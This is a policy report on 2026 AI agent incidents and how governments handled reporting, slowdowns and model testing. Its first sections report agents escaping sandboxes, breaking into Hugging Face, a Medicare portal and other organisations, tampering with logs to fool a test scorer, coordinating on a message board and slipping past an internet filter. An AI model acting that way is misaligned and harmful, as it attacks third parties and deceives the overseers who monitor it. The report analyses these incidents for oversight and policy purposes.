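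Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it had already gone to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff found evidence on 20 July that their own agents were responsible, and the company admitted it publicly on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

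On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traced the badly configured tests behind these breaches back to April, so the earliest breach probably went undisclosed for about three months.

The slowest case was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from government emails. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

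The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained about OpenAI's delay. He also promised to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

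The Chinese case was milder. On 6 August Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment. Britain's AISI had developed the environment, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, but AISI did not necessarily run the test. The model reached the internet without hacking anyone else (Moon, 2026, *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*). Neither Moonshot nor AISI commented immediately (The Straits Times, 2026, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*).

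AISI had an accident of its own from 25 to 28 July, when agents in one of its cyber tests tried to attack real people and organisations. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. None of these actions is known to have caused harm. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had switched off some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their models. State testing therefore carries some of the same danger as a developer's own tests.

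| Incident | Who found it | Who made it public | Time from the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 days after the peak, then 8 |
| Three organisations | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Australia's prime minister | 83 days to the agency, 97 to the public |
| Kimi K3 | Frontier Security | Frontier Security | Unclear |
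| AISI's own test | AISI | AISI | About a week |

No regulator found any of these incidents.

### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face attack?

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the Hugging Face attack with the law's four kinds of critical incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

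Arnold and Llerena thought it was far from clear that the attack met all these conditions. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services was more definite, telling a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions to fool the test's automated scorer, which looks much more like deception. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, though KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took the exclusion to apply. The hardest condition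 to meet is still the increase in catastrophic risk, since the attack caused little damage.

The other rule books differ in whom they make responsible for reporting.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Did they cover this attack? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, according to officials | $1 million per violation |
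| New York | Developer to a state office | 72 hours | Not yet in force | $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union | Developer to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 5 days for a serious cyber breach under the Code of Practice | Arguably | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | Operator of the affected network to the cyberspace authorities | 4 hours for most companies, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Only if the damage were large enough | Fines under cybersecurity law |
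| Britain | Certain digital and essential services to their regulators | 72 hours | No duty on the developer | £17 million |

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the shorter deadline does not change which incidents qualify.

EU rules come closest to covering the attack. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, but the Code of Practice that OpenAI signed expressly includes serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could still have argued that the prototype that led the attack was for internal use only and had never been on the European market. The Commission also could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August, three weeks after the attack.

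China has the shortest reporting deadlines, under cybersecurity measures in force since November 2025. Whoever runs the affected network must report incidents above certain thresholds, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. If both companies had been Chinese, the platform would have had four hours to report a serious enough attack, and the developer would have had to report only damage to its own network. Under the measures, officials can also be more lenient with a company that took sensible precautions and reported promptly, which reduces the temptation to hide an incident.

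In Britain, too, the duty to report falls on the victim. A bill before Parliament would require a first notice within 24 hours, but as drafted it does not cover a developer whose agents attack somebody else.

### Deadlines that start at discovery

OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack a day after finding the evidence, so none of the deadlines for developers would have produced an earlier warning. But if the deadlines had applied to the Medicare case and started on 12 August, New York's would have ended on 15 August, the EU's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's on 27 August. OpenAI's email arrived two weeks after California's deadline.

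Even then, no deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew about the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery gives more time to a company that monitors its agents badly. OpenAI proposed a remedy on 22 August, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. It asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the text). This would be an improvement, and it is a notable request from a company whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill vetoed in 2024. But the proposal is closely modelled on the last accident and would not cover a model that deceived its developer without leaving the company's network.

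State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he has a reasonable case. The bill set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident, but only if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether that condition was met, too.

Arnold and Llerena would rather have developers report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risk, including unexpected abilities and failed safeguards, before anyone is hurt. For incidents still under way, they suggest sending a brief notice first and the details later. Officials would receive more unimportant reports, but overlooking a near miss is far worse than having to read a short notice.

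A report to the state would not necessarily have informed the public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential reporting channel, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to the text on CounselStack. Californians therefore depend on officials to act on the reports, which officials may pass to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

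### What governments did next

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who can subpoena documents, announced an investigation of the attack. Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI but got little, according to Mission Local. A letter from individual members cannot compel a company to hand over documents. The Federal Trade Commission was also pursuing its wider investigation of the industry.

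In late August the European Commission used a stronger tool, sending developers binding requests for information under the AI Act. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The answers are confidential, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission share information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. American officials might then learn about an American company from the Commission.

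Britain announced on 12 October that it would extend two pilots that used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI will work out how to respond to agent incidents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also says that ministers will consider ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses under the cybersecurity bill.

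Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected that the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". In comments quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she warned that even the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services. The Medicare breach supports her objection, because Services Australia could not have reported an intrusion it did not know about, while OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before sending the email. Repairing government software is useful whatever Parliament decides, but a reporting duty has to cover developers as well as victims.

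Chinese officials spoke mostly about American models. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. In August a foreign ministry official had told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported. Neither statement covered how a Chinese developer should report an escape like Kimi K3's.

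Australia, which had the clearest grievance, set up a task force and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, argued that governments should first enforce their existing laws against breaking into computers. Those laws may be hard to apply, because they usually require that somebody intended the intrusion.

### What companies revealed by choice

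Almost everything the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from voluntary disclosures. Hugging Face published its own technical account in July. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page report the same day. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. From these they established that some 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. The common belief had been that the agents were after the test's answers, but they could already produce answers.

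METR praised OpenAI for setting an excellent precedent, and the access was generous for a voluntary review, but OpenAI set the limits. Mission Local reports that the researchers could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives an even shorter period, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and corrected the failure. They could therefore explain the agents' behaviour in detail, but not what managers knew in May and June or why the tests continued. The public commission on Three Mile Island had answered questions of that kind.

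The detailed Medicare timeline became public on 23 November, when an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Parliamentary pressure got the government to release the documents, but they included OpenAI's messages only because officials had received them.

The incidents are a better test of companies than of countries. Most of the developers were American, so there was no comparable failure inside a Chinese company to test China's rules, and Europe's powers to enforce its rules took effect too late to be used in the July incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic look worst partly because they published what happened. A developer that has reported nothing may have better controls or weaker monitoring, or it may not disclose its incidents.

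The attacks also did too little damage to test anyone's power to halt a model. Hugging Face shut out the agents, and OpenAI decided what to do with its models afterwards. If the agents had attacked a hospital network or a power company, officials would have needed to identify the developer and order it to stop within hours. In July, OpenAI itself took a week after the attack's peak to discover that the agents were its own.

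## Does central state control make a slowdown easier to enforce?

To slow the development of stronger AI models, a government would have to make developers comply, probably while developers in a rival country carried on. China's leaders can stop a company within days, without waiting for a court or a legislature, which would help them impose a slowdown if they wanted one. So far they have wanted faster progress. The same control would also make it harder to convince other governments that a Chinese slowdown was real.

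### The case for central control

To enforce a slowdown, somebody has to decide on it, define what companies may not do, detect and punish those that do it anyway, and keep the restrictions in place while rivals continue.

| Step | What a slowdown needs | Why central control should help |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | An order that covers every frontier developer | A few leaders can agree in private, and no court or opposition party can block them |
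| Define | A limit on compute, on abilities or on using AI to build AI | Officials can issue a broad rule and decide later what it means |
| Detect | Knowledge of what companies run in their data centres | Officials can inspect at will, and the state owns the power grid |
| Punish | A penalty larger than the gain from cheating | Officials can close a company or detain its managers |
| Persist | A limit that lasts while foreign rivals advance | Leaders do not face competitive elections |

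### Share sales, video games and Bitcoin

China's earlier crackdowns support the first claim. The authorities halted Ant Group's share sale, which was due to raise about $34 billion, only ten days after the company's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech.

Officials also stopped licensing new video games from late July 2021 until April 2022. This was easy to enforce because no company may sell a game in China without a licence. Officials could block new chatbots in the same way by refusing to accept filings. But game studios kept developing games during the freeze, and AI companies could keep training models while they waited to launch them.

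China's government was less persistent once economic growth was at stake. In December 2023, regulators proposed limits on spending in video games, and Tencent and NetEase lost about $80 billion in market value. Within weeks, the official in charge lost his post and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website.

China's ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for a limit on AI training, because officials had to find computers and switch them off. Miners earn new coins by using computers to solve numerical puzzles. The State Council called for a crackdown in May 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates from miners' internet addresses that China's share of mining fell from 44% that May to zero in July. The world's total mining power fell by 38% in June, so most Chinese miners probably did switch off their computers.

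In September 2021, however, China's measured share of Bitcoin mining jumped to 22%. Miners could hardly have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought that many had kept mining secretly behind foreign internet addresses and later became less careful about hiding. In October 2025, the industry site Hashrate Index still put China's share at about 14%.

Some cryptocurrency miners had official protection. In 2023 a court gave Xiao Yi, a former party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, a life sentence for taking bribes and abusing his power to help a mining company. He had subsidized the company and told officials to falsify figures on its electricity use, which reached a tenth of the city's total. Most of this happened before the national ban, but Beijing was already discouraging mining. The case shows that a local official can prevent detection for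 years, even though the Chinese state can punish severely.

Large AI training runs should be harder to hide than Bitcoin mines. A miner can divide machines among many small sites, while a frontier developer normally needs tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them. But China's leaders regard AI as a national priority, whereas they saw Bitcoin as a nuisance and were content to lose the industry to other countries. A city that hosts a leading AI company also has more to lose from a shutdown than Fuzhou did.

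### The export-control draft of October 2026

China's most detailed attempt to define dangerous AI concerns exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. Of those 23, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal on 3 December, after the consultation had closed. Under a temporary rule, exporters have had to register such exports since the day of the announcement.

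A frontier model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about Chinese technology, compared these conditions with existing models.

| Condition | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 training operations | None; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
| At least two trillion parameters | Four |
| A place in the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking |

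Using three conditions makes the limit harder to avoid than a compute threshold alone. If a company designed a model with slightly fewer than two trillion parameters, officials could still apply the limit to it under the third condition. This flexibility also means that companies cannot be sure which models the rule covers, and foreign governments would find it just as hard to tell whether China was enforcing it.

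China's draft AI export curbs would not slow AI development inside the country, because companies could still train models of any size. The ministry proposing them said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft list also protects commercial secrets such as chip designs, so safety was not the only motive.

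It would not stop most open releases either. The ministry offered "automatic licensing" for open-source exports, which Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, interpreted as a way to monitor releases rather than obstruct them. He added that officials could later use the licences to delay or block a release. That would give Beijing some control over open weights, where it now has little.

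In the short term, the draft may have sped up releases. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so companies have a reason to publish before the final rule. DeepSeek released DeepInfer, software that helps AI models run faster, four days after the announcement. Colville thought the new rules might have covered it. DeepSeek may have planned the release long before the announcement.

### Did the draft make new models safer?

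Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities in the weeks after the announcement. The draft export controls gave them a clear reason to do so. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the controls would ban exports of AI that can write malicious code, adapt it to avoid detection and attack critical infrastructure or government systems.

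But other causes are at least as plausible for some of the changes. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. Tencent released Hy4 in early November, so it had about three weeks to respond to the draft. That is enough time to add filters or adjust a finished model, but not to remove hacking material from the training data and retrain a large model. American developers had also been restricting their most capable cyber models for months. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave a safety reason in November, telling an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities would soon be strong enough to do real harm, according to Ding and Anderson. Alibaba may have withheld the weights of its latest model partly to earn more from customers who pay to use it online.

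The draft probably influenced how far the companies went but is unlikely to explain all the changes. Comparing versions of the same model for Chinese and foreign users could test its effect. If a company weakened a version that it offered only in China, export rules would not explain the decision.

Even if the draft caused every change, that would be limited evidence about enforcing a slowdown. Most customers do not need a model that can attack a power grid, so a company loses little by removing that ability. A general slowdown would also delay the improvements that customers pay for.

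### Beijing's own wish for speed

In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania wondered why a state so willing to suppress possible harms had not tried to slow AI research. As an example of this suppression, he cited a Chinese version of a video-game trailer that blurred out smoking and dancing.

China's leaders most likely expect to gain more from AI than they fear losing. An AI model that spreads forbidden political ideas threatens the Communist Party directly, while a slowdown might leave China dependent on American technology. Central control makes it easier to enforce a decision to speed up AI development as well as a decision to slow it down. If leaders order faster development, local officials and regulators have little power to object, and a scientist who thinks the order is dangerous has no independent newspaper or court to turn to.

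### How American models were stopped in 2026

The United States managed the first step as quickly as China had in the Ant case when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came in a Commerce Department letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, though some headlines attributed it to the White House. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

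The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026). On the day of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company said it had seen the method find only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

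The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating weaknesses in safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also cited a Politico report that the administration had earlier asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. The order worked after the request had failed, which is some evidence that legal authority matters even in a country that relies on voluntary promises. But the order stopped only one company's models, for 18 days, and did not slow development of the next ones.

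Developers paused more of the work itself. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run got around an internet filter, OpenAI went further and paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

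These pauses, which no law required, show that a private company can decide quickly and accept a real loss. But they came after frightening incidents, and the companies chose what to pause and when to resume. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back work in August, so neither could gain as much from the other's caution. A company that paused alone for a year would be under much more pressure to resume.

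The White House has not tried to make such pauses compulsory. Trump opposed slowing down in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). So neither Beijing nor Washington has taken the first of the five steps, though both have shown they can stop a company.

### The debate over pacing

Pressure for a slowdown has come largely from people who build the models. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Pacing means controlling how fast AI abilities improve without stopping all development.

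Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea of a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make models safer.

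An Anthropic co-founder proposed that companies first give outside evaluators permanent access, that developers in democracies then agree on limits, and that democratic governments finally seek an agreement with China. He said that in the second step, democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, or Chinese developers would overtake them. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chips and stronger measures against the theft and copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

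Critics in both countries questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares publicly. He did not think the industry should police itself. In June, after an earlier Anthropic report on slowing down, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had also raised the share sale. Global Times, a Chinese party newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

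A commercial motive does not make Amodei's warning wrong. But the Chinese objection has some merit, because he was asking China to cooperate on a slowdown while the United States tried to keep China behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that Beijing would never accept a deal that left it permanently in second place. He wanted Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

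Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, challenged the idea of waiting for a larger lead. In a December essay for ChinaTalk, she wrote that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer about how far ahead the United States needed to be. In her view, people who fear losing the race keep finding new Chinese advantages, such as talent, electricity and data, that matter little at the frontier. For example, of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra power cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks.

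Qian is right that "get ahead first" can postpone a slowdown forever if nobody says how far ahead is enough. But Amodei's limit still applies, because even a real lead can be too short. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese developers were six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too. If American companies delayed each release by six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to copy it.

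Delaying a release does not slow development inside the company. Limiting compute would, but it would also reduce the American lead over China by more. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so a developer that gave up half its compute would fall back about six months on that trend. That would erase nearly all of the current lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. ChinaTalk expected them to, and concluded that the United States would lose some of its lead but probably not all of it.

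At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws on risk assessment, auditing and outside evaluators, as well as speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress. Since the American lead is nowhere near that long, he wanted the United States to pause as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international deal.

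All these proposals still need a definition that an inspector could apply. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. A limit on compute is the easiest to measure, but better algorithms would gradually weaken it. A limit on using AI for AI research is closer to Amodei's main worry, but an inspector would have to decide whether an engineer who asks a model to fix some code has violated the limit.

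### Stopping a company and proving it to a rival

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of relying on a centrally controlled state's word. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing biological weapons. The next year it set up Biopreparat, which appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products but secretly developed biological weapons. At its height, Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspection system, and Western governments had suspicions but little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

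Central control would have let the Soviet government close Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme, with one order, but it also helped the government hide the programme. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat, and no Soviet newspaper or court could challenge them.

An open country can also have trouble proving its good behaviour. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the American programme still existed until he toured the sites in December 1991.

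A rival could know even less about an AI slowdown. When OpenAI paused training, Chinese officials could rely only on the company's statements and press reports. Leaks, lawsuits and congressional inquiries make a long deception harder in the United States than in China, but the US government has kept its voluntary testing framework secret. Only the Chinese government will learn more about Chinese companies from the country's new export registrations.

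Detection also has to be fast. If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret training programme, the chance that they still haven't found it after six months is 0.9^6, or about 53%. A cheating country that trails its rival by only six or seven months could therefore catch up before the rival knew.

Neither government is likely to slow down for long without better checks than these. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that each country could use alone and methods that need the other's cooperation. IFP recommended that the two governments use their new AI dialogue to prepare for verification before they agree on any limit. This preparation would be useful even if the talks failed, because nobody can invent a reliable inspection system during a crisis.

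Central control could help other countries verify a slowdown if China's leaders wanted to be believed, since they could order every company to admit inspectors. The Soviet Union similarly let American inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles. Large data centres are also difficult to hide, but the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing.

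## Are countries converging on developer self-assessment plus state testing?

The United States and China could check each other's promises more easily if they tested models in similar ways. Developers test their own models in every country discussed so far, and several governments have set up bodies that test some of those models again. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese rules with the EU's Code of Practice and the laws of California and New York in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, and saw "emerging global convergence" on safety frameworks. They were partly right, because governments mostly agree that the developer should test first, but they differ on which dangers the tests must cover and on whether anyone can act on a bad result.

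### A definition that can fail

To judge convergence, we can compare who sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, who tests a dangerous model, who sees the full results and who can halt it. Two countries have converged on one of these tasks if the same kind of body does it in both, and does it for catastrophic risk. A looser standard that counted any resemblance would make convergence easy to find. A claim that the world is converging has to hold for both the United States and China, because nearly all frontier developers are there.

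| | Who writes the danger thresholds | Who tests | Who sees the full results | Who can halt the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The state, for content; nobody has to for catastrophic risk | Developer, then officials, mainly for content | Developer and cyberspace authorities | Cyberspace authorities, for public services |
| United States (federal) | Developer | Developer; federal testers if it agrees | Developer, and federal testers for their own tests | No general power; one export order in 2026 |
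| California | Developer, in a framework it must publish | Developer | Developer; the state gets summaries | Courts, if somebody sues |
| European Union | Developer, though the AI Office can object | Developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office may | Developer and AI Office | Commission, for the EU market |
| Britain | Developer | Developer; AISI if the developer agrees | Developer, and AISI for its own tests | Nobody |
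| South Korea | Developer | Developer | Developer and science ministry, once a model qualifies | Ministry, if the developer breaks the law |
| Japan and Singapore | Developer | Developer | Developer | Nobody, under AI law |

Only the testing column is nearly uniform, and even there China's compulsory tests barely cover catastrophic risk. The last column varies most. California sued OpenAI in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A judge might eventually order changes, but that is very different from the Chinese authorities' power to refuse a filing.

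Governments have still moved in this direction since early 2023, when none had an institute for testing frontier models and no law required a developer to publish a safety framework.

### The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most had published one by December 2025, but the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had not.

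The Chinese industry's commitments of December 2024 also included the promise to test before release, but not the promise to stop. An update in July 2025 added five companies and a request that signatories strengthen their assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. They also cited a report that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. Chinese developers may therefore behave more like American ones than their documents suggest, but outsiders cannot check this.

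Europe, California and New York have since turned part of the Seoul promise into law. Zhang and colleagues argued that China could easily do the same, because safety frameworks fit the prevention and monitoring phases of its existing system for emergencies. TC260 already has guidelines for generative AI emergencies, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. But Zhang and colleagues were recommending that Chinese regulators make frameworks compulsory, so their paper is better evidence that China could converge than that it has already done so.

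### What the international network found

The institutes that test AI models for governments have an international network. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The members founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its mandate changed too, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

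The network has run three joint tests. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, published that July, was the largest and tested AI agents in two parts, which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes.

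In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore led tests of two models in nine languages, with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools. The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with top scores of about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversation. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the drop is only a rough sign that safeguards designed for chat work less well for agents.

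The testers also used two other models to judge the agents' conduct. The models' judgments differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. This matters for any institute that hopes to make up for a small staff by automating its tests.

For the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-source models through public hacking exercises. They found that the models had run into bugs in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. If a model fails 50 of 100 tasks and runs into bugs on 20 of those, it scores 50%, but its real ability could be as high as 70%. The true figure is probably lower, because the tasks could still be solved another way, but that much uncertainty would make a 60% threshold useless.

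These exercises show that institutes in different countries can agree on a method. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, which builds on an American government document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But the results did not affect whether a company could release a model. The institutes published them without naming the models, so customers could not use them to avoid the worse one. The institutes did not list the United States, home of most frontier developers, as a participant in the second or third exercise.

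### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The newest form of checking involves private organisations instead of the state. In September 2026, Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. Altman then promised to do the same.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI. It has given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly object to a redaction. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, has less access and needs approval to publish.

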